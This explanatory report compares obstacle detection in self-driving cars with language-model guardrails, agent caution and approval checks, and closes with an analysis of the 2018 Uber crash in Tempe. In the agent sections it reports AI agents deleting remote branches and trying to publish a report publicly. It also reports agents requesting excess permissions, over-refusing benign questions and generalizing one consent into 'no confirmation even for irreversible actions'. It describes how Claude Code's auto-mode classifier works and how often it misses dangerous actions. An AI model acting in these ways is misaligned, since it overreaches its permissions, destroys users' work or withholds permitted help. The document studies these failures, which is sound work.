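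A lidar detects filled space directly, but a camera-based system has to learn what filled space looks like, which makes it depend on object categories again. *O3N* (2026) reports that most occupancy methods still train on a fixed list of categories. A network that learned about filled space from cars and walls could leave the cells of a strange object empty. *OccAny* (2026) reports that existing methods also generalize poorly because they depend on labelled data from the same setting and on exact knowledge of the sensors' positions. Measuring missed obstacles requires tests made for the purpose, because a half-metre box fills only a handful of the 640,000 cells and an average over the whole map would hardly reveal the miss.

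### Road-obstacle benchmarks

*Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year on US roads between 2011 and 2014. Most tests of whether software can detect such objects use photographs. A network typically learns the 19 categories of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and then scores every pixel of a new image by how likely it is to belong to an obstacle or unfamiliar object.

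Fishyscapes, an early benchmark, has one set of street scenes with foreign objects pasted in and another with real objects on real roads. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) considered pasted objects unrealistic and used only real photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Its anomaly track has 100 images with objects, anywhere in the scene, that do not fit any Cityscapes category. Its obstacle track has 327 images of roads with objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, including scenes at night and in snow.

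The obstacle track counts anything enclosed by the drivable road as an obstacle, whatever its category. Chan and colleagues chose this definition partly because the boundaries between categories such as car, van and rickshaw are fuzzy. However, they included only unfamiliar obstacles, so a method that detects unfamiliar objects can do well on the track without being able to detect obstacles in general.

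In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) point out that a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane, where detectors trained on strange-looking objects can overlook it. To address this, they made more than 6,000 training images by moving ordinary roadside objects onto the road. The resulting detector had few false alarms on the obstacle track but did badly on the very small objects in the real Fishyscapes images. There it wrongly flagged 11.6% of ordinary pixels, compared with 0.5% for the PixOOD method.

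### Results and false alarms

The table gives results on the obstacle track, in percent. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles, averaged over all recall levels. The false-alarm rate (FPR@95) is the share of ordinary road pixels wrongly flagged when 95% of obstacle pixels are detected. The object score is an F1 score for whole obstacles instead of pixels.

| Detector | Average precision | False-alarm rate | Object score | Source |
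|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| Largest logit, DINOv2 network | 42.7 | 4.3 | 21.9 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| Deviation from road | 51.3 | 3.8 | 43.2 | Varghese and colleagues |
| PixOOD | 88.9 | 0.30 | 50.8 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| LR | 92.0 | 0.20 | 78.4 | Shoeb and colleagues |
| RbA | 95.1 | 0.08 | 57.4 | Shoeb and colleagues |
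| OoDDINO | 94.5 | 0.05 | not given | Mu and colleagues |
| MultiShiftSeg | 95.3 | 0.07 | not given | Mu and colleagues |

Many of these figures come from a review, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025). *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, September 2026) reported a new best result on the track.

An image on this track has about 810,000 road pixels, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 810 wrong pixels per image. If they were all in one place, they would form a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, about the size of a small obstacle. At ten images a second, a car could face several false obstacles every second or hardly any, depending on how the errors are spread. The effect of this spread is visible in the object scores, where RbA did much worse than LR despite its higher average precision.

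The rankings also change with the test. On LostAndFound, a similar collection of small objects on German roads, LR again had the best object score, 72.6%, but it had to flag every ordinary pixel to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. LR builds on a model that outlines only what it is prompted to, so it probably missed some obstacles completely.

RbA and LR were also trained on objects from other image collections, which served as examples of the unknown. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object is still unknown to a network trained on such examples.

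All these figures cover only the road. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) rescored a version of PixOOD on LostAndFound using the whole image. Its false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 70.5%, and its average precision fell from 87.5% to 0.2%, because it flagged so much of the surroundings. A car wouldn't brake at that rate, because it can ignore most alarms in the sky and on buildings. But it needs to know where the road is, and if it ignores everything off the road, it will also ignore a child about to step off the kerb.

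Speed is less of a problem than it was. De Martino and colleagues ran their version at 75 images a second on a computer made for vehicles, but only at reduced resolution. On railway scenes, the same design at that resolution flagged 37% of ordinary pixels, and the best result at high resolution was still 30%.

### Comparing detectors with and without categories

The most direct comparison comes from Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*. They used SAM 2, a general model that outlines whatever a user points to, and pointed it to the road. Each pixel's obstacle score is

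*s* = 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)),

where *z* is the model's logit for "road". A logit of 5 gives a score of 0.007, and a logit of −5 gives 0.993. The detector therefore needs an idea of what road looks like, but none of what obstacles look like.

On the obstacle track, the detector that recognizes only road had a false-alarm rate of 3.8%, compared with 16.6% for an ordinary classifier's softmax confidence. On LostAndFound, the rates were 3.2% and 33.2%. The classifier had the better average precision on the anomaly track, 28.0% against 14.6%. Unusual objects can appear anywhere in that track's images, and the road detector can't distinguish an unusual object beside the road, such as a camel, from an ordinary one, such as a hedge, because neither is road.

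The classifier was at a disadvantage, however, because SAM 2 was trained on far more varied images. When Shoeb and colleagues tested the largest logit of a classifier built on DINOv2, another broadly trained model, the false-alarm rate was only 4.3%. Most of the reduction in false alarms may therefore come from better training rather than from dropping the categories. The road-based detector still has the higher object score, 43.2% to 21.9%, but Varghese and colleagues had also filtered out implausible detections.

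The strongest detectors in the table do use known categories. PixOOD stores 1,000 typical examples of each category and flags anything that doesn't fit any of them. To prevent false alarms, SAFe cancels detections in regions that a second model recognizes as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. Like Aurora's label for exhaust, these categories help the system rule out harmless things without naming the obstacle.

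Controlled tests are scarce, and none of these comparisons keeps the network and its training the same while changing only whether the detector uses categories. The comparisons also measure only detection in images, and Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how such detections affect a vehicle's planning.

Detecting obstacles without categories also has weaknesses. Varghese and colleagues had to prompt SAM 2 with three points on the road, two points above it and a box around the lower 70% of the image. On one set of videos, average precision was 93% with all of these prompts and 7% with a single point. They warn that an obstacle close to the car can cover one of the road points. The model might then mistake the obstacle for road, and errors are most dangerous at that distance.

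A detector also has to follow an object from image to image before the software can measure how fast it is growing in view. In videos of dogs, rolling balls and skateboards, the simple tracker that Varghese and colleagues used made slightly more errors than there were objects to follow. The best tracker in their comparison scored 0.37, where 1 is perfect, and it used later images that a moving car would not have yet. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2026) tested 11 methods on four video benchmarks. They argue that detectors should use successive images together because the contents of those images are strongly correlated.

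### Lidar and open-world detectors

Lidar measures shape and distance directly, but methods for detecting unfamiliar objects in lidar scans produced many false alarms when Nekrasov and colleagues tested them. They adapted five methods from image research and used a 128-beam lidar, mostly placing objects on quiet roads. A scan had around 100,000 points, of which typically only a few dozen belonged to the object. When catching 95% of the unfamiliar points, the best method also flagged 58% of the ordinary ones, and the worst flagged all of them.

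These figures measure whether the software recognized the objects as strange, not whether it detected them. In one scan, the network confidently labelled a chair in the road "other-vehicle". The test counts this as a failure, but the lidar had measured the chair's position, and a car that avoids all occupied space would have avoided it. The label could still do harm if the software then predicted that the chair would move away as a vehicle might.

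A more purely geometric method removes the ground points and groups the rest into objects. Nekrasov and colleagues report that its results are often noisy and depend heavily on the settings, and that it misses many smaller objects. A low object is hard to separate from the ground when only a few beams hit it.

Open-world object detectors draw boxes around objects, including ones outside their training categories, and some accept free-form descriptions of what to find. *OoDIS* (2024) tested publicly available detectors on unfamiliar road objects and found that even those that accept descriptions had clear weaknesses in difficult conditions.

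### Harmless obstacles and dangerous empty roads

The benchmarks don't measure how often a car would brake for something harmless. They count every object on the road as an obstacle, so an alarm for a paper bag is scored as a correct detection. Their false-alarm rates include only cases where part of the road surface, such as a shadow or manhole cover, is mistaken for an obstacle.

An overhead bridge is the easiest of the harmless cases to resolve, because geometry alone is enough. Suppose its underside is 5 metres above the road and the camera is at 1.5 metres. The bridge grows in the image just as a wall would, but its underside rises from 2° above the horizontal at 100 metres to 8° at 25 metres, while an obstacle at camera height stays level. This difference is small at long range, so if the car's nose tips up by 2° and the software does not correct for it, a bridge 100 metres away seems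 to be at camera height.

Steam is a harder case because, like exhaust, it can reflect enough laser light to be marked as an obstacle in an occupancy map. Radar passes through steam, so comparing the two sensors can indicate that the cloud is not solid without identifying it. But a weak radar return does not prove that the path is clear, because cardboard and foam also reflect radar weakly, and a person may be standing behind the steam.

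A bag drifting in the road is a real object, and it may have the same position, size and closing speed as a rolling stone. Its fluttering path suggests that it is light. But a car that waits to see the flutter is waiting to identify the bag, or at least to learn its weight, which is the one property that matters.

Deep water is dangerous even though nothing sticks up from the road. To reduce false alarms, Varghese and colleagues discard any detection whose estimated depth matches that of the road around it. They acknowledge that this can affect flat debris and spills, which they consider less dangerous than objects that stick out. That is reasonable for a flattened carton but not for a flooded underpass, because the water surface looks equally flat whether the road is 5 centimetres below it or a metre. To estimate how deep the water is, the software has to recognize it as water and know the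 shape of the road underneath, for instance from a stored map.

Designers could also require the car to confirm solid ground ahead, instead of only checking for obstacles. The occupancy map would then need a third state, "not observed", for places where the sensors receive no usable signal. Still water often leaves such a gap because it reflects the laser pulse away from the car. A thin film of rain can do the same, so a car that stopped for every gap would be of little use in wet weather.

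A planner that relies only on geometry may drive into a lane closed by cones. Cones 3 metres apart leave room for a car 2 metres wide to pass between them, and the planner avoids only filled cells.

### Hardness, fragility and behaviour

Even a perfect detector of filled space would not measure how much harm a collision would do. The obstacle track gives a stuffed toy and a tree stump the same label, although a car could drive over the toy but not the stump. In 2024, a Waymo car hit a utility pole that its software had given too low a score for the damage it could cause.

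Fragility matters as much as hardness. A rolled-up carpet and a person lying in the road can have the same length and height. The difference matters only if the car can't stop comfortably, because the software may then have to choose between hitting the object and swerving towards another car, and the right choice depends on whether the object is a carpet or a person.

An object's likely behaviour also affects the response. Shoeb and colleagues point out that avoiding an animal differs from avoiding lost cargo because the animal may move. They contrast a roadside billboard with a walking pedestrian in an unfamiliar outfit. Tracking can tell these two apart without naming either once the pedestrian has taken a few steps, but it can't tell the billboard from a pedestrian standing still and about to cross.

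## Experiments on unfamiliar requests to language models and agents

A language model receives every request in full, unlike a car, whose sensors can miss an obstacle. But it is hard to decide whether a request is harmful when it resembles nothing the model's developers anticipated. Many developers leave this decision to a separate safety classifier, or guardrail, which reads the user's messages or the model's answers and can block them.

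### Classifiers built on a list of harms

A typical guardrail starts from a list of harm categories, such as violence, fraud and privacy. *Aegis2.0* (2025) lists 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. People label thousands of example texts, and the classifier learns from the labels. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that such a classifier is not given the written policy behind the labels. It has to infer the policy from what the harmful examples have in common.

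*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier of this type, called LEG. A language network turns each word of a request into a list of numbers *h*ᵢ that also reflects the words around it. LEG then combines these lists into one,

*v* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*h*ᵢ,

where the weights *α*ᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for words that matter more. A last layer computes logits for "safe" and "unsafe" from *v* and applies softmax, as an image classifier does.

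Some guardrails also name the category of harm. If a harmful request fits none of the categories, the guardrail may pass it as safe or put it in the wrong category. A wrong category does little damage if the system refuses all harmful requests alike, but more if the response depends on the category and a user who mentions suicide gets a response meant for fraud. *Aegis2.0* gave human labellers an "Other" category for harms missing from the list and a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous texts.

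### Leaving categories out

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when a harm fits none of the categories they are given. They removed half of the harm categories at random, showed each model unsafe texts and images, and asked whether any remaining category fitted. Across seven tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 15 to 43 out of 100 and GPT-4o-mini had 32 to 57, because both tended to force unsafe content into the remaining categories. Yu and colleagues' own model, trained on incomplete lists, scored 57 to 68. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "none of these" would score about 67 if half of the items belonged to the removed categories.

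Deciding only whether a request is harmful seems easier. LEG was trained without any examples of four harm topics and then tested on those topics. The table gives F1 scores for the safe-or-unsafe decision.

| Topic | In the training data | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

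LEG had presumably learned signs of harmful intent that violence and fraud share with other topics, but a request for copyrighted text can look like any other request for text. If all the test prompts on copyright were harmful, the drop in F1 means LEG caught about 45% of them instead of 77%. The test covers only four topics from one dataset, and a truly new kind of harm might resemble copyright more than violence.

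Guardrails can also be poor at detecting harms that are on the list. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that they performed much better on some categories than on others, probably because developers had paid too little attention to certain risks.

### Changing the policy at run time

Newer guardrails read a written policy along with each request, so developers can cover a new harm by editing the policy instead of retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that in 46.3% of cases, the larger model judged a text correctly under every policy it was given, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better.

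*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply increasingly unfamiliar policies. It includes three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The simplest has separate rules, the next adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expresses similar rules through invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. The table shows how often models identified exactly which rules a conversation broke.

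| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| In invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Part of this decline comes from the number of rules. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's results would mean that it misjudged about 3.8% of individual rules at the first level, 3.6% at the second and 6.0% at the third. Its error rate per rule would not have risen with the exceptions, but would have risen by about two thirds with the invented concepts. The specialized guardrail's trouble with exceptions came mostly from handling the whole policy at once.

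A system can decide whether to block a message without identifying every rule the message breaks. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports that a small model that reads its policy at run time averaged 84.5% accuracy on safe-or-unsafe decisions. Training on known harms still helps. In *DynaGuard* (2025), a model trained only to follow written rules did worse on standard safety tests than one trained on an equal mix of rules and examples of harm.

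### Risk cues in text and in actions

Severity is one cue that can apply across categories. A classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for severity, because a mild insult may be easy to recognize, while a vague question about a poison may be innocent or may precede a death. *BingoGuard* (2025) found only a weak correlation between confidence and severity, so its guardrail reports severity separately. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses a continuous risk score and tests it on texts in five tiers, from benign to extreme, under three levels of strictness. Such a score lets a children's service and a novelist's writing tool use the same classifier with different thresholds.

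Signs of distress are another cue. A user may sound desperate while asking about debt, exams or medication, and the system can respond to the distress without first identifying the problem. OpenAI describes models that recognize distress and guide people to professional care when appropriate, and ChatGPT can show local helplines. Showing a helpline number needlessly does the user little harm. OpenAI also says it may involve the police in rare cases of acute distress when it believes the user is under 18. Involving the police needs stronger evidence because a false alarm would be much more serious.

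An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands or sending emails. Its actions provide cues that are often easier to read than the purpose of a request:

- **Irreversibility:** in an incident at the AI company Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program), and it deleted the ones on the remote server.
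- **Reaching outside the task:** another agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site.
- **New permissions:** an agent that needed only to read billing data requested full administrative control.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system whose developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. A click could do almost anything, so a language model judges whether to ask for approval.

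Agents don't reliably respond to such cues on their own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and 61.8% of those that asked only for information, so the prospect of a lasting change did not make them more careful. When the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had already received it in 74% of the failures.

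### A file of unknown purpose

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent finds a large file whose purpose it can't determine. It could delete the file, move it to a holding folder or ask the user. The table gives invented figures for how many minutes of the user's time each option would take, assuming a 5% chance that someone needs the file.

| Choice | File not needed | File needed | Average |
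|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 600 | 30 |
| Move aside | 0.5 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The agent should move the file if the chance that someone needs it is between about 0.09% and 7.5%, ask if the chance is higher, and delete the file if it is lower. Moving the file is like slowing a car gently, and it can also cause harm, because a running program may depend on finding the file in its old place.

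The agent can also investigate before choosing. Oh and Ok (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, propose that an agent list specific ways in which an action could be wrong and test each one without changing anything. Here it could check whether a program has the file open, whether other files mention it, and whether a backup exists. These checks take seconds, and nothing about the file requires the agent to act sooner.

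Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on similar decisions in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 27 earlier models acted in 95% of runs when the user's claim was true and in 28% when it was false. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never acted on a false claim.

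The models' caution depended on a visible sign of trouble. In another set of tasks, two records matched the user's description, such as two flight reservations under the same name. When the search tool reported two matches, the newest models never acted without clarification. When it returned only the first match, with no hint of another, they acted in 93–100% of runs. A note that other records might match reduced this to 3–14%, but it made them almost as reluctant when there was only one record. Zhao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an agent's tools return the same output in a safe case and a dangerous one, the agent must act equally often in both until it asks a question. Improving the search tool is often an easier fix than making the agent more cautious.

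Zhao and colleagues accept acting under doubt if the agent tells the user while the action can still be undone. An agent that moves the unknown file should therefore tell the user. When they gave 13 earlier models a way to undo their actions, the more hesitant models acted more often. But of the 12 models that acted despite a second match, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs.

### Approval prompts and automatic checks

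Asking works only if the user considers the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The 97% doesn't measure how many prompts users accept without reading, because most commands are safe to approve.

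An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a programming session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. If the owner of the unknown file caught mistakes at the same rate, asking permission to delete it would lose 28 minutes on average, almost as much as deleting it without asking.

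Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a classifier to review actions instead of the user. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them within the project need no review, partly because version control makes edits easy to inspect. The classifier checks most other actions against more than twenty rules on matters such as irreversible loss, data leaving trusted systems and weakened security. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags.

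| | Needless blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions missed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the second stage is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. The miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

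A needless block usually leads to one retry, because Claude is told the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude stops and asks the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Age estimation

ChatGPT's age estimation applies protections before identifying a user's age. OpenAI began rolling it out to consumer accounts in January 2026, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. Gulf News' *ChatGPT will now guess your age to protect teens from sensitive content* lists signals that include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. If the system isn't confident that a user is an adult, it applies the settings for under-18s, which block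 graphic sexual content among other things. Uber's 2018 software did roughly the opposite by giving objects labelled "other" less attention than those it had identified.

This default also restricts some adults by mistake. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system restricts 95 of them along with 10% of the adults. Then 90 of the 185 restricted accounts, or 49%, belong to adults. An adult can remove the restrictions by verifying their age, but a later prediction can move an account from the adult settings to the protected ones, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Some adults may also prefer keeping the restrictions to proving their age to an outside company.

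### Needless refusals

Benchmarks for over-refusal contain harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest includes questions such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. A false alarm on such a question suggests that a classifier is reacting to words instead of their meaning.

How often LEG wrongly flagged harmless prompts in XSTest depended heavily on its training data. The larger version flagged 1.6% of them after training on one dataset and 22.0% after training on another. For the smaller version, the rates were 5.6% and 40.0%.

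Chatbots can refuse far more often in sensitive fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign questions about biological research 91.7% of the time. This figure is weak evidence about refusals in general, because it comes from only 12 prompts with five attempts each, in a field where developers have reason to be strict. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of all the prompts, but these included borderline ones, so its low rate does not necessarily show good judgement. A useful benchmark has to count both needless refusals and failures to refuse, as the paired tasks in *AgentAbstain* do.

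Small error rates can add up over a long task. If auto mode needlessly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 100 of them has about a 33% chance of at least one needless block. That is tolerable when a block only leads to a retry, but a car that braked hard for no reason on a third of its journeys would be dangerous.

### Where the comparison with driving fails

A text system can often pause without much harm, whether for a few seconds to run a second check or for an hour to wait for an answer, whereas a car keeps moving. Guarantees for agents that ask for help depend on a timely answer, so they are much more realistic for an agent handling a file than for a car approaching a pedestrian.

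Pausing isn't always safe. A person in crisis may need an immediate reply, and an agent repairing a failed service may prolong the failure by waiting. Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. In Liu and colleagues' tests, several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which would have left the traveller without a flight.

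A box in the road takes up space whatever it is, but harm in text depends more on meaning, and no word or phrase is harmful in every context. Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 sometimes misread a chatbot as endorsing a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied. Text also differs from road obstacles in that some people disguise harmful requests as harmless ones.

Irreversibility is closer to a physical cue, but whether an irreversible action is harmful still depends on what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. An agent can also treat consent to one action as consent to later ones. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete one recently added file without asking for confirmation. The agent saved a note for future sessions that the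 user wanted no confirmation "even for irreversible actions".

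## The 2018 Tempe crash and its repeated reclassifications

Uber's self-driving software was still changing its label for a pedestrian when the car no longer had enough room to stop. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, the test car, a modified Volvo SUV, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

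### The last six seconds

NTSB investigators reconstructed the approach from data that Uber supplied. Radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres ahead, and every later label came from the lidar. In the table, "next lane" means the lane immediately to the left of the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
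| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
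| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

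The car was slowing before the alert only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road continuously for more than five seconds, and no sensor failed. The problem was how the software used those detections.

### Five design choices

The software discarded an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's label. After each change, it therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with a single known position and predicted that she would stay there. In *What's my role?*, Ryan et al. (2024) use the crash to study how responsibility is shared in such systems, and they also single out this loss of path information.

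Uber's software erased an object's history when its label changed, but a tracker can keep that history. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a test of roadside lidar, one object's label passed through several classes as its estimated size grew, but the software kept tracking it as the same object. The most frequent label was right for 47 of the 48 valid tracks. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, whom the software classified as a pedestrian. The study suggests using an object's history to keep its label stable.

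The software predicted that objects labelled "other" would stay still, although it had not determined where they were going. This was particularly harmful 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was entering the car's lane from the left. The software planned to pass to her right, the direction she was walking. The plan would have worked for a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for the car to pass her on that side.

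The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a similar account. The NTSB analysis describes a narrower limitation. The software could identify such pedestrians, and could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians long enough to measure their movement, but it had no built-in expectation that they might cross. The Board's documents are not entirely consistent, because they also attribute the failure to classify Herzberg to the absence of a crosswalk. On either reading, the designers had not accounted for jaywalking, although Uber trained its operators to expect it and operators said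 they encountered jaywalkers on test drives.

The other two choices concerned braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (rate of change in braking) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, during which Uber expected the operator to take over. IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted the operator at the start of that second, but according to the NTSB's final report, it gave no alert.

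After the one-second delay, the software would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually, even if braking hard would soften the impact. This rule is hard to justify even for a designer who worries a lot about false alarms, because the second of checking had made a false alarm less likely, and hitting a pedestrian at 25 mph instead of 39 mph does much less harm. The NTSB concluded that the rule increased the risk of testing on public roads.

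Uber's software could brake hard, but only within the rules just described. Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Early accounts described the braking rules more simply. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the Board's preliminary report, which said, citing Uber, that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) still describes emergency braking as disabled, which was true of Volvo's system.

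### The last moment for a full stop

Uber's limits make it possible to calculate when the car had to start braking to stop short of Herzberg. Let *v* be the speed, *a* the maximum braking and *j* the maximum jerk. Braking takes *t* = *a*/*j* seconds to build up to its maximum, and the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* − *jt*³/6 + (*v* − *jt*²/2)²/(2*a*).

At 45 mph, *v* is 20.1 m/s. With *a* = 7 and *j* = 5, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach full force. The car covers 25.9 metres in that time and slows to 15.2 m/s, then needs another 16.5 metres to stop. The total is about 42 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds.

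The real car was going slightly slower than 45 mph, and its logged speeds put the deadline at about 2.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB report, the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, which gives a similar deadline of 2.3 seconds. All three figures fall within the period when the software used the label "bicycle" and predicted a path along the next lane, which gave it no reason to brake.

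The Board's report also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, which is how long the car would take to stop from 44 mph with its brakes fully applied, decelerating at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. That stop takes about 21 metres, a distance the car covers in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph. The brakes could therefore have stopped the car in a much shorter distance than Uber's limits allowed. Most of the difference comes from the jerk limit. If the software could have braked at 7 m/s² at once, the car would have needed 29 metres to stop instead of 42.

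Action suppression began about a second after the deadline, so removing it would not have made a full stop possible within the other limits. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when suppression began. If it had started braking then, with its jerk still limited to 5 m/s³, it would have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph instead of 39. With a limit of 20 m/s³, the speed would have been about 22 mph. The suppression mattered mainly in combination with the jerk limit and the late prediction.

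A car can avoid hitting someone crossing its path by slowing enough for them to walk clear. Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have performed, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the car arrived late enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the situation on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

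Volvo's system also had to classify a pedestrian before braking, so its results don't support acting without a label. But they suggest that the crash might not have been fatal, even with a late identification, if the car had then braked hard.

### Slowing down while the label changed

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that the car should have slowed to give itself time to resolve the uncertainty. There were no other cars on the road, so slowing would probably have been safe. A natural trigger would have been the label's switching back and forth, which began 3.8 seconds before impact.

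If the car had started slowing at that point by 2 metres per second every second, well within Uber's limits, it would have reached Herzberg's position about three quarters of a second later than it did, at about 25 mph. At her walking pace, she would have been 1.3 metres further on, which might or might not have put her and the bicycle clear of the car. In practice the result would probably have been better, because the software would also have had more time to recognize the danger and brake harder.

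The same rule would slow the car for many harmless objects. Ivanovic and colleagues found in Lyft's data that labels switch often in ordinary traffic. A car that slowed for every switch in a neighbouring lane would be annoying and sometimes dangerous to drive behind. A better trigger might combine an unstable label with movement towards the car's path, but the software would need a tracking history to detect that movement.

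### What the discarded history contained

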